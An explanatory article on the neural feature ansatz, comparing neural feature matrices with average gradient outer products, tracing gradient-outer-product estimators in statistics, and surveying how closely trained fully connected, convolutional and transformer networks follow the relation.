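# The neural feature ansatz: average gradient outer products as an account of what neural networks learn

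## The neural feature ansatz and the two matrices it compares

The neural feature ansatz (NFA) is the hypothesis that training a neural network makes two matrices, which can be computed for any layer, proportional to each other. The first is computed from the weights alone and measures how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. The second measures how much the network's output changes when the layer's input shifts slightly in each direction. If the two are proportional, the layer most amplifies the directions that most affect the output. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed the ansatz in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* to answer a long-standing question in deep learning theory, which is how a network learns to pick out the parts of its input that matter for a task. "Ansatz" is a German word that mathematicians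 and physicists use for a trial form of a solution that they write down first and justify later.

### Layers, weights and gradients

A layered network turns an input, a list of d numbers, into an output in several stages. Layer l receives a vector hₗ(x), multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weight matrix Wₗ, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to every entry of the result:

hₗ₊₁(x) = φ(Wₗ hₗ(x)), starting from h₁(x) = x.

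A common choice of φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits φ. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs come close to the labels in a set of examples. The standard procedure, gradient descent, computes at each step which change in the weights lowers the error fastest.

The ansatz uses a different gradient, that of the network's output with respect to its input. If the output f(x) is a single number, ∇f(x) is the list of its d partial derivatives. Entry i is the rate at which the output changes as the i-th input coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. The calculation does not use labels or training error. A network with several outputs, such as one score per class, has one gradient per output, and these form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian, J(x). The same calculation applies at later layers.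 One can treat hₗ(x) as the input to the rest of the network, write fₗ for that remaining part, and differentiate fₗ with respect to hₗ(x).

### Fixed features and learned features

Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the vector hₗ(x) the features at layer l. Feature learning is the change in these vectors during training that increases the influence of task-relevant directions. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) describes it as dimensionality reduction that training algorithms perform implicitly.

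What this buys is easiest to see from a method that lacks it. A kernel machine is a predictor that adds up similarities. Its kernel K(x, z) is a function that scores how alike two inputs are; the Laplace kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖), falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For training inputs x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ⁿ⁾ the prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = α₁K(x, x⁽¹⁾) + … + αₙK(x, x⁽ⁿ⁾).

Training sets only the coefficients α, in the simplest case by solving n linear equations, and does not change K. A kernel that depends on plain distance therefore still weights every coordinate equally after training, whether or not the coordinate is useful.

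For the target f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², the inputs (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, −2) and (1, 1, 0) have values 1, 1 and 4. The two inputs with value 1 are about 7.1 apart, farther than any other pair, while (0, 1, −2) and (1, 1, 0) are only about 2.2 apart although their values differ. The third coordinate accounts for most of every distance but has no effect on the target. A kernel machine can still fit all three labels exactly, but the irrelevant coordinate will make its predictions for new inputs less accurate until it has enough training examples to compensate.

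Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with all layers trainable and one with the first layer frozen at its random starting values. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trainable network made significantly fewer errors on new images. Its first-layer weights had concentrated on the pixels where glasses appear.

### The neural feature matrix

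Radhakrishnan and colleagues read such a pattern off the weights using the Gram matrix WᵀW, which they named the neural feature matrix (NFM). Here Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. A Gram matrix holds the inner products of a set of vectors, in this case the columns of W. Column i contains the weights from input coordinate i to the layer's neurons. The i-th diagonal entry of WᵀW is the squared length of that column, and the entry for coordinates i and j is large when both feed the same neurons in the same way.

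Directions matter as well as single coordinates, and for those one needs eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor. For any direction v of length 1,

vᵀ(WᵀW)v = ‖Wv‖²,

so an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is an input direction that the layer amplifies strongly. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that the layer ignores.

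Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* that the ansatz uses WᵀW instead of W because WᵀW determines what W extracts from its input, except for a rotation or reflection of the result. That exception can matter, because φ acts on each neuron separately and would give a different output if the result were rotated. The NFM therefore describes what a layer lets through, but not what the neurons then do with it.

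### The average gradient outer product

The outer product of a vector g with itself, ggᵀ, is the square matrix whose entry (i, j) is gᵢgⱼ. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a predictor f over n data points is

AGOP = (1/n) Σₚ ∇f(x⁽ᵖ⁾) ∇f(x⁽ᵖ⁾)ᵀ.

At a deeper layer, fₗ and hₗ(x⁽ᵖ⁾) replace f and x⁽ᵖ⁾. With several outputs, one averages J(x⁽ᵖ⁾)ᵀJ(x⁽ᵖ⁾), which is the sum of the gradient outer products of the individual outputs.

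*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) gives a plain reading of the entries. A diagonal entry is the average squared derivative with respect to one coordinate, and an off-diagonal entry is the average similarity between the derivatives for two coordinates. For whole directions, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, point to the identity

zᵀ(AGOP)z = average over the data of (∇f(x) · z)².

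The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small change to the data changes the output most, on average. This average is of squared changes in the output, so positive and negative changes at different points do not cancel.

For the target (x₁ + x₂)² the calculation takes a few lines. The gradient is (2(x₁ + x₂), 2(x₁ + x₂), 0), and at the three inputs from before it gives:

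| Input | x₁ + x₂ | Gradient | Each of the four entries for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 5) | 1 | (2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| (0, 1, −2) | 1 | (2, 2, 0) | 4 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (4, 4, 0) | 16 |

The average of 4, 4 and 16 is 8, and the AGOP is

```
8  8  0
8  8  0
0  0  0
```

Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 16, along the direction (1, 1, 0). The direction (1, −1, 0) has eigenvalue zero because raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by the same amount leaves the target unchanged. The third coordinate direction, (0, 0, 1), also has eigenvalue zero.

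Principal component analysis, the usual tool for finding important directions in data, would give nearly the opposite answer here. It finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, without using the target. The third coordinate has a variance of about 8.7 over the three points, against 0.22 for each of the other two, so the first principal component points almost entirely along it. The variance along (1, 1, 0), the only direction that matters, is 0.11. The two methods can agree more closely on real data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that the eigenvectors of their feature matrices for face images strongly resemble EigenFaces, which are the principal components of such images.

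The AGOP also corrects the fixed kernel's misleading distances. If the squared distance between x and z is (x − z)ᵀ(AGOP)(x − z), then (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, −2) are at distance zero, as they should be, and both have squared distance 8 from (1, 1, 0). Recursive feature machines, an algorithm from the same 2022 paper, apply this kind of re-weighting to kernel machines. This is possible because the AGOP exists for any differentiable predictor, not only neural networks, as *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) stresses.

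The worked example used the target as the predictor. The target is usually unknown, and the AGOP describes a fitted model on a finite sample. The expected gradient outer product (EGOP) is the same kind of matrix for the true target function, averaged over the whole input distribution. If the three coordinates are independent standard normal variables, the EGOP of (x₁ + x₂)² happens to equal the matrix above, with its four 8s. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, use a less trivial case: five coordinates arranged in a ring, with the target equal to the sum of the products of neighbours. The derivative with respect to each of these coordinates is the sum of its two neighbours. For standard normal inputs, the EGOP has 2 on the diagonal for the five coordinates, 1 for pairs that share a neighbour, and 0 everywhere else, however many irrelevant coordinates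 the input has.

For a target that is a polynomial of degree p in r out of d directions, Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that kernel regression on inputs re-weighted by the EGOP needs a number of examples that grows like rᵖ. With a fixed kernel, the number grows like dᵖ. If r = 2, d = 100 and p = 3, this is 8 compared with a million, ignoring constants. The AGOP of a model that has learned enough about the target approximates the EGOP. If the ansatz also holds, the first-layer weights of such a network encode the structure of the task.

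### The ansatz and its later forms

As Radhakrishnan and colleagues first posed it, under the name Deep Neural Feature Ansatz, the relation covers every layer of a fully connected network and holds throughout training:

WₗᵀWₗ ∝ (1/n) Σₚ ∇fₗ(hₗ(x⁽ᵖ⁾)) ∇fₗ(hₗ(x⁽ᵖ⁾))ᵀ.

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Parthe Pandit and Mikhail Belkin published the work in *Science* in March 2024 as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. The 2023 paper on convolutional networks had already extended the ansatz to layers that apply the same filters to each small patch of an image. For these layers, the gradients are with respect to patches, and the sum runs over patches as well as images.

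The ansatz does not hold by definition, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. A network with one hidden neuron, weights (1, 1, 0) and the squaring function as φ computes (x₁ + x₂)². Its NFM has 1 in the four entries for x₁ and x₂ and 0 elsewhere, which is an eighth of the AGOP, so the ansatz holds exactly. But (x₁ + x₂)² also equals 2x₁² + 2x₂² − (x₁ − x₂)², so a network with three hidden neurons, whose weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), can compute the same function. The AGOP is unchanged, but in the entries for x₁ and x₂ the NFM now has 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it. Its largest eigenvalue belongs to (1, −1, 0), a direction in which the function does not vary. The ansatz is therefore a claim about which of the many possible sets of weights training arrives at. Some agreement is guaranteed, however, because a direction that W maps to zero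 cannot affect the output and so has eigenvalue zero in both matrices.

Later work usually adds an exponent:

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^α, with α > 0.

Raising such a matrix to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. With α = 1/2, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1, so the strongest direction dominates less. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses 1/2 and credits the choice to the *Science* paper. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) leave the power open and state the relation for any weight matrix in a model. For networks without nonlinearities, Tansley and colleagues derive an exponent that depends on depth. A free exponent makes the claim easier to satisfy, since an investigator can pick the value that fits best. But no positive exponent makes the relation hold for a network like the three-neuron one above,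 because every positive power of the AGOP has the same eigenvectors in the same order.

Exact proportionality is an idealisation, so researchers report how close the two matrices come to it. The most common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as one long vector and divides the inner product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala call the result the neural feature correlation. For the NFM and the AGOP it lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if they are proportional. It is 1 for the one-neuron network above and 0.32 for the three-neuron network.

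Radhakrishnan and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which first subtracts the mean entry from each matrix and can give a different value from cosine similarity. For example, a layer whose NFM is the identity matrix, and which therefore favours no direction, has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the AGOP of the worked example but a Pearson correlation of 0.32. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala acknowledge that the values in trained networks stay below 1 and depend on architecture and training. *K-Inverse-RFM* accordingly states the ansatz more loosely, saying that the two matrices are "highly correlated".

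### The word "mechanism"

Both the preprint and the *Science* article have "mechanism" in the title, and the claim goes beyond a resemblance between matrices. Radhakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had identified how fully connected networks learn features, namely by "progressively re-weighting features in proportion to the influence they have on the predictions". They offered this as an explanation of several known oddities, including networks' reliance on spurious cues and the sudden late improvement on test data called grokking. They also concluded that if networks learn features through the AGOP, other models can use it to learn features directly, without backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of error gradients with which networks learn. The 2023 paper went further for images and called the AGOP the mathematical origin of the edge detectors in convolutional networks.

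However, a proportionality between the two matrices does not establish which comes first. Calling it a "mechanism" adds the claim that the weights follow from influence on the output. The proofs in the 2022 paper covered restricted cases, such as training on a single example from zero initial weights.

The proponents have not always put it so strongly. In *How do neural networks learn?*, UC San Diego's news release about the *Science* article, Belkin spoke of a mechanism "explaining at least some" of how networks pay attention selectively. In the abstract of an October 2024 talk, *How do neural networks learn features from data?*, Radhakrishnan still used the phrase "unifying mechanism". A year later, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, including Belkin, described the ansatz as a "conjectured mechanism" and "an educated guess" that lacked a theoretical basis.

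## Gradient outer product estimators in statistics

Statisticians began to estimate gradient outer products almost thirty years before Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared them with network weights. Their aim was sufficient dimension reduction, which means finding the few combinations of many input variables on which a response depends, before modelling how it depends on them. If a response depends on only two combinations of fifty measurements, an analyst who knows those combinations can plot the response against them and use two inputs instead of fifty in any later regression.

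The standard setting is the multi-index model,

y = f(x) + noise, with f(x) = h(Ux).

Here x has d coordinates, U is a matrix with r orthonormal rows, where r is much smaller than d, and h, the link function, is unknown. The rows of U span the central subspace. U is not unique, because one can rotate its rows within that subspace and change h to compensate, but the subspace is unique if r is as small as possible. The earlier target (x₁ + x₂)² has r = 1, U = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and h(z) = 2z².

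### Why the EGOP identifies the central subspace

By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇h(Ux).

Every gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the rows of U. The weights change from point to point, but the rows do not. Averaging the outer products gives

EGOP = Uᵀ E[∇h(Ux) ∇h(Ux)ᵀ] U,

where E denotes the average over the input distribution. A direction at right angles to the central subspace has zero inner product with every gradient, so the EGOP maps it to zero. Now suppose that the EGOP also maps some direction v inside the subspace to zero. Then the average of (∇f(x) · v)² is zero, and f does not change along v anywhere in the data. One could drop v from the subspace, so r was not as small as possible. The range of the EGOP, meaning the set of vectors it can produce, is thus exactly the central subspace, and the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues form a basis for it.

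This result concerns the true function, which the analyst does not know. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that naively estimating the gradients of an unknown function of many variables is typically no easier than estimating the function itself. The estimators below differ mainly in how they get around this difficulty.

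### Average derivatives

The earliest of them average the gradient itself. With a single index, f(x) = g(β · x), the gradient at x is g′(β · x)β, and its average is β multiplied by the average slope of g. Härdle and Stoker, in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, used this in 1989 to determine β up to scale without specifying g. One does not even have to estimate a gradient of f. If the density p of the inputs falls to zero at the edges, integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p:

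E[∇f(x)] = −E[y ∇p(x)/p(x)].

Dividing by an estimated density is unstable where data are thin. Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, avoided the division by weighting the gradient with the density, which gives

E[p(x)∇f(x)] = −2E[y ∇p(x)].

Their estimator is root-n consistent, which means that its error shrinks like 1/√n, so that four times as much data halves it.

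However, the average gradient can miss a direction that the function depends on. The derivative of x₁² is 2x₁, so if x₁ is symmetric around zero, positive and negative slopes cancel and the average gradient is zero. The EGOP still detects the direction because it averages squared slopes. For a standard normal x₁, the average of 4x₁² is 4.

Symmetry is not the only difficulty, since a single average vector cannot span two directions. The function x₁ + x₂² has gradient (1, 2x₂). For standard normal inputs this averages to (1, 0), which misses x₂ altogether, while the EGOP is

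```
1  0
0  4
```

and contains both directions.

*Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction* (Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues, 2001) cites Alexander Samarov (1993) for the observation that the first eigenvector of the averaged outer products is the direction in which f varies most. Samarov based his estimators on a kernel estimate of f. Hristache and colleagues judged the conditions for this approach quite restrictive for real data, mainly because points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart.

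### Local slopes and adaptive windows

A more direct way to obtain gradients is to fit a small linear model around each data point, giving nearby points more weight. The vector of fitted slopes at the i-th point, bᵢ, estimates ∇f there, and the average of bᵢbᵢᵀ estimates the EGOP. Statisticians call this the outer product of gradients method. *An adaptive estimation of dimension reduction space* (Xia, Tong and colleagues, 2002) built on it to develop minimum average variance estimation (MAVE). MAVE forces all the local slopes into one shared subspace as it fits them, rather than looking for common directions afterward, and picks the subspace that leaves the least unexplained variance. Most earlier methods achieved a fast convergence rate for the directions only if the analyst made the estimate of the link function rougher than is best for prediction, and MAVE removed that requirement.

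Free local fits need wide windows when d is large. A linear fit in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 points in its window, so with n evenly scattered points the window's width must be at least of order n^(−1/d). For d = 10, halving the width takes about a thousand times as much data. Wide windows average the slope over regions where it changes, and reducing the measurement noise does not remove the resulting bias.

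Hristache and colleagues reduced this bias by using the first, poor estimate to reshape the windows for the next one. They multiply the estimated gradients by simple test functions, such as 1, xⱼ and xⱼxₖ, and average the results. Each average is a combination of gradients, so it lies in the central subspace apart from estimation error. The constant function 1 gives the ordinary average derivative. For the target x₁², the test function x₁ recovers the direction that the ordinary average lost, because the average of 2x₁² is positive. They make these averages the columns of a matrix B and use BBᵀ in place of the average gradient outer product.

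1. Fit a linear model around every data point, using spherical windows, and compute B from the slopes.
2. Replace the squared distance ‖x − z‖² with (x − z)ᵀ(I + ρ⁻²BBᵀ)(x − z), where I is the identity matrix and ρ is a number below 1. The windows become ellipsoids, narrow along the estimated directions and long across them.
3. Refit the slopes in the new windows and recompute B. Then lower ρ, enlarge the windows overall, and repeat, for about 2 log n rounds.

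Stretching a window in an irrelevant direction brings in more points without adding bias, because f is constant in that direction. With more points, the window can be narrower in the relevant directions, where width causes bias. Recursive feature machines follow a similar loop, with a kernel machine in place of the local fits.

Hristache and colleagues proved that the error falls like 1/√n when the central subspace has at most three dimensions. They assumed a link function with bounded second derivatives, normally distributed noise, and inputs that spread through the whole space. The limit of three comes from the number of points per window. By the last round ρ has shrunk to about n^(−1/3), so the windows are roughly that wide in each of the r relevant directions and cover most of the range in the others. Each window then holds on the order of n^(1−r/3) points, which is a constant number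 when r = 3 and too few to fit anything when r = 4. With more than three relevant directions, the method still works with wider windows but converges more slowly.

Their simulations show how much the repetition contributes. In one, the inputs were uniform on a cube, and the response was a polynomial in two combinations of the inputs, with a little noise. The error in the table is 0 if the estimated subspace contains every relevant direction and 1 if it contains none. SIR II is a variant of sliced inverse regression, which groups the data by response and studies how the inputs are distributed within each group.

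| Inputs (d) | Data points (n) | First fit | Last fit | SIR II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.330 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.109 | 0.022 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 800 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| 50 | 800 | 0.617 | 0.062 | 0.265 |

With 50 inputs, the first fit misses most of the structure but captures enough for later rounds to reduce the error tenfold. With only 100 points, the gain is much smaller. Changing the noise level confirms that the first fit's error is mainly bias. When Hristache and colleagues quadrupled the noise's standard deviation, for d = 10 and n = 400, the first fit's error rose only from 0.107 to 0.117, while the last fit's rose from 0.014 to 0.040. They tuned the competing methods for the best result and left their own at default settings. Even so, the comparison with SIR II is less informative than it looks, because inverse regression relies on assumptions about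 the input distribution that, as they acknowledge, the simulated data may have violated. Dalalyan, Juditsky and Spokoiny (2008) later developed another algorithm within the same structure-adaptive approach.

### Cheaper estimates and faster rates

If the purpose is better prediction and the directions are only a means to it, a rough estimate of the EGOP can be enough. One can fit a kernel estimate fₙ, approximate its i-th partial derivative by the difference quotient

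(fₙ(x + teᵢ) − fₙ(x − teᵢ)) / 2t,

where eᵢ is the i-th coordinate direction and t a small step, and average the outer products of the resulting vectors. This estimate still converges to the EGOP under mild conditions on the data. In 2016 Samory Kpotufe and colleagues used an even simpler summary, the average size of each partial derivative, to weight the coordinates in a distance. Such weights can switch off an irrelevant coordinate, but they cannot single out a direction like (1, 1, 0), for which one needs the off-diagonal entries.

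Engineers know the same matrix from Paul Constantine's work on active subspaces, a method for studying computer simulations with many adjustable parameters. The function is the simulation itself, which they can run at any input and often differentiate, so they largely avoid the main statistical difficulty, which is estimating gradients from scattered, noisy data.

Some earlier methods converged slowly, and others needed strong conditions on the inputs, such as an elliptically symmetric distribution. In *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimate the outer product of smoothed gradients and obtain an error of the form C_d/√n for a general class of distributions with Gaussian or heavier tails. The factor C_d depends on the number of inputs, so the rate in n alone does not determine how much data a problem with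 hundreds of inputs requires.

### Finding the subspace before fitting the function

Zhu and colleagues answer that question for an estimator close to the one in the neural network literature. They fit a single kernel machine with a fixed kernel by kernel ridge regression, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of kernel values before solving for the coefficients α, to make the fit less sensitive to noise. They then compute the machine's AGOP at the training inputs and take the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their main result is that these eigenvectors can recover the central subspace even when the kernel machine predicts badly.

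This happens because kernel ridge regression learns the low-degree parts of a target before the high-degree parts. Suppose the target is a polynomial in r directions and n = d^(p+δ), with p a whole number and δ between 0 and 1. For the kernels in question, which depend on the inner product of two inputs, the fitted function captures the part of the target of degree p or less and almost nothing of higher degree. The AGOP of the fit therefore approaches the EGOP of this low-degree part. If the low-degree part varies in all r directions, its gradients span the whole central subspace, so the subspace can be found without the higher-degree terms.

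One of their test functions has a single relevant direction z and equals

z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

The two terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance for standard normal z. Learning the whole function with a fixed kernel takes on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million for d = 100. The linear term is enough to find the direction, and the theorem requires only d^(1+δ) examples for this, or between 100 and 10,000 for d = 100, again ignoring constants. With that many examples, the predictor has learned the linear term but leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

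The saving depends on the target. If the target were z₁ plus a fourth-degree polynomial of the above kind in z₂, the low-degree part would reveal z₁ but not z₂. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has no low-degree part, and finding the subspace takes about as many examples as learning the function.

The proof also assumes that each input coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and that the number of relevant directions and the degree of the polynomial stay fixed as d grows. It further requires low coherence, meaning that the relevant directions are spread over many coordinates. Some condition like this is necessary because x₁² always equals 1 on such inputs, so a target that squares a single coordinate is constant and has no direction to find. The square of a sum of many coordinates still varies. Zhu and colleagues describe their precise condition as sufficient but not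 necessary, and considerably weaker than the usual ones in matrix completion, the problem of filling in missing entries of a matrix.

In their experiments, with d = 100 and ten repetitions per setting, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small as the sample grew, while the test error was still relatively large. They also tried normally distributed inputs, and directions that each involved only about four coordinates, which violates the coherence condition. They concluded that recovery works under broader conditions than the theorem guarantees. The theorem does not cover targets that are only approximately low-dimensional, as in most real data.

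This result supports the idea that a model can use its own AGOP to improve its features, since even an inaccurate model has an informative AGOP. Zhu and colleagues prove that re-weighting the inputs by this matrix, plus a small multiple of the identity, amplifies the relevant directions relative to the rest, but they only conjecture how much the next fit improves. The kernel here is fixed and there are no weight matrices to train, so an AGOP that identifies the relevant directions is not by itself evidence that a model has learned features in its weights.

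### Directions that vary across the input space

A single matrix for the whole data set cannot describe a function whose relevant directions differ from place to place. For example, suppose points are scattered around a circle and the response depends on the angle θ but not on the distance from the centre, as sin 2θ does. At every point the function varies in only one direction, along the circle. But averaging over the full circle gives an EGOP proportional to the identity matrix, which does not single out any direction.

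The statistician Sayan Mukherjee and his co-authors had already used gradient outer products for data on curved surfaces. *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning* (Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate matrix around each point x* where a prediction is needed. The algorithm gives nearby data points the largest weights, fits local linear models at a sample of them, and takes the weighted average of the gradient outer products. This matrix defines a new distance, which determines new weights, and the cycle repeats with ever narrower windows. The algorithm keeps the prediction from the round with the lowest error on held-out points. Each update mixes the latest matrix with the previous one, because otherwise the window's width can swing between too large and too small.

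Kokot and colleagues also give a reason for defining distance with the gradient outer product rather than another matrix. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a bell-shaped window around x*. The bias of a local average is at most a constant times tr(EGOP · Σ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Its variance is of order 1/(n√det Σ), which falls as the window's volume grows. For a fixed limit on the bias bound, the window with the largest volume has Σ proportional to the inverse of the EGOP. Distances in such a window take the form (x − x*)ᵀ(EGOP)(x − x*), the same re-weighting as in the first worked example. The argument relies on an upper bound on the bias that is not always tight, so another matrix could do better in a given case.

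Suppose that the function varies only along a smooth k-dimensional surface and is constant in the directions perpendicular to it. The mean squared error near x* then falls like n^(−4/(2k+5)), regardless of how many coordinates the data have. Without this structure, the rate is n^(−4/(d+5)). For k = 2 and d = 50, halving the error takes about five times as much data with the structure and about 14,000 times as much without it. These rates require a function with four derivatives and a non-zero gradient at x*. They also assume an idealised version of the algorithm that is given the exact local EGOP in every round and starts from a small enough window, whereas the practical algorithm has to estimate the EGOP from the same limited data.

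The practical version did well on simulated configurations of malonaldehyde, a small organic molecule. The data had 50 coordinates but lay near a two-dimensional surface. With 10,000 examples, it predicted the molecule's backbone angles with a mean squared error of 0.00043, compared with 0.012 for an ordinary kernel average with a tuned window. The kernel average is a weak baseline because it treats all directions alike.

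On five-dimensional data around a helix, two-layer networks were about as accurate as a network built to use a three-dimensional subspace, but the local algorithm had a far lower error at moderate and large sample sizes. Kokot and colleagues take this as a sign that none of the networks fully adapted to the curve. A first layer has one weight matrix, and therefore one NFM, for all inputs, so it has the same limit as a global EGOP. Later layers receive transformed inputs and can in principle overcome this limit. On ring-shaped data like the circle above, for example, a deep transformer-based network learned to ignore the radius almost completely, as the local algorithm did.

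## How closely trained networks follow the ansatz

The NFM and the AGOP are highly correlated in most trained networks. The correlation depends on how researchers trained the network and prepared the two matrices, so a figure such as 0.85 means little without those details.

### Fully connected networks

In their 2022 preprint, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 121 tabular classification tasks with an average of 29 input features. For each task, they trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, using gradient descent on small batches of examples. The median Pearson correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was above 0.85, but up to half of the tasks could have had much lower correlations.

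They also trained smaller networks, with five hidden layers of 64 neurons, on images. Five tasks were yes-or-no questions about face photographs from the CelebA collection, and the sixth was to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The Pearson correlations were:

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Rosy cheeks | 5 o'clock shadow | Necktie | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
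| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.920 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.777 | 0.923 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.817 | 0.595 |

The agreement in the first layer is striking because each matrix has about 764 million entries, since a CelebA image consists of 27,648 numbers. The leading eigenvectors of the two matrices look the same when drawn as images. The agreement is less consistent in deeper layers. The correlation for glasses falls to 0.69 in the third layer and returns to 0.99 in the fifth, while for SVHN it declines at every layer.

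The table leaves out the output layer because comparing the NFM and the AGOP there would not test the ansatz. No φ follows that layer, so its Jacobian is its weight matrix, and the NFM and the AGOP are equal even before training.

As a control, Radhakrishnan and colleagues correlated each trained NFM with the same layer's NFM before training. In the image networks, the correlation was below 0.01 in the first layer and between 0.14 and 0.43 in the others. Training had thus changed the NFMs a great deal, and the trained NFMs correlated far more strongly with the AGOPs than with their initial versions.

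The preprint also varied the network and the training procedure on the 121 tabular tasks:

| Network | Training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hidden layers of 64 neurons, with sigmoid, sine, hyperbolic tangent or leaky ReLU as φ | Adam, default initial weights | Median above 0.65 in every layer |
| 5 hidden ReLU layers, with widths from 64 to 1,024 | Adam | Higher in narrower networks |
| 1 hidden ReLU layer of 256 neurons, with initial weights of standard deviation 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸ | Adam | Higher with smaller initial weights |

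Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It is hard to tell whether the other activation functions caused the lower median, because these runs also differed from the main experiment in optimizer, width and initial weights.

The trends for width and initial weights are easier to interpret. Under a common initialization scheme, very wide networks behave like kernel machines with a fixed kernel and hardly change their features, and large initial weights have a similar effect. The correlation is therefore highest where other theories also predict the most feature learning, so the ansatz does not hold for every network that fits its training data.

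### Convolutional networks

In a convolutional layer, a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels has 27 weights. W then has one row of 27 numbers per filter, and the NFM is a 27 × 27 matrix, however large the image. The patch-wise AGOP has the same size. With gₚᵢⱼ as the gradient of the rest of the network with respect to the patch at position (i, j) in image p, the ansatz becomes

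WᵀW ∝ Σₚ Σᵢⱼ gₚᵢⱼ gₚᵢⱼᵀ.

A 224 × 224-pixel photograph contributes about 50,000 patches to this sum if the layer takes a patch at every pixel. The function being differentiated includes everything after the layer, such as pooling or normalisation, so the definition covers most architectures.

In their 2023 study of these networks, Beaglehole and colleagues tested all the pretrained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models in the PyTorch library. These image classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Pearson correlation exceeded 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG13, and in most layers overall. To save computation, they measured only the first layer of each block in the ResNets, which came to 50 layers in ResNet152. The correlations were lower in ResNets with random weights than in the trained ones, so the architecture alone does not produce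 the agreement.

This is perhaps the best evidence that the relation occurs outside experiments designed to find it. The creators of these networks had no reason to favour the ansatz, and they used normalisation, skip connections, data augmentation and elaborate training schedules.

Beaglehole and colleagues then trained another architecture, SimpleNet, on five image datasets. They used Adadelta, an optimizer with adaptive step sizes, together with weight decay and very small initial weights. The correlations were again consistently high. They were not limited to poorly trained networks, since these networks classified images well, with a test accuracy of 95.13% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

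A third experiment varied the design of shallow networks trained with Adam on ten datasets. Larger patches slightly lowered the correlation. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, gave higher correlations than average pooling or no pooling. These values are cosine similarities, so they cannot be compared directly with the ImageNet figures.

Beaglehole and colleagues also applied the two matrices to photographs to see what they do to an image, which a correlation does not show. They multiplied every patch by the square root of the NFM or the AGOP and plotted the length of the result at that patch's position. In VGG11, both matrices highlighted objects and their edges.

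### Recurrent networks and transformers

The 2024 *Science* article made a broader claim than the preprint. In its abstract, Radhakrishnan and colleagues list recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step with the same weights, and transformer-based language models among the architectures whose features the AGOP captures. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala say earlier work found high correlations in all layers of practical models, including vision transformers and GPT-type language models.

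Their own experiments included a GPT-type model trained on Shakespeare. Its attention layers use separate weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention compares queries with keys to determine how much of each value to pass on. Each of these matrices has its own NFM, and the AGOP averages over token positions much as it averages over patches in a convolutional network.

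Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala used large initial weights for this model, for a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, and for fully connected networks trained on six image datasets. With these weights, the ordinary correlation was lower than one computed from the weight changes alone, especially early in training and in deeper layers, though in most settings the gap closed by the end. These models are far smaller than current commercial language models, so the results do not establish how closely the ansatz holds at that scale.

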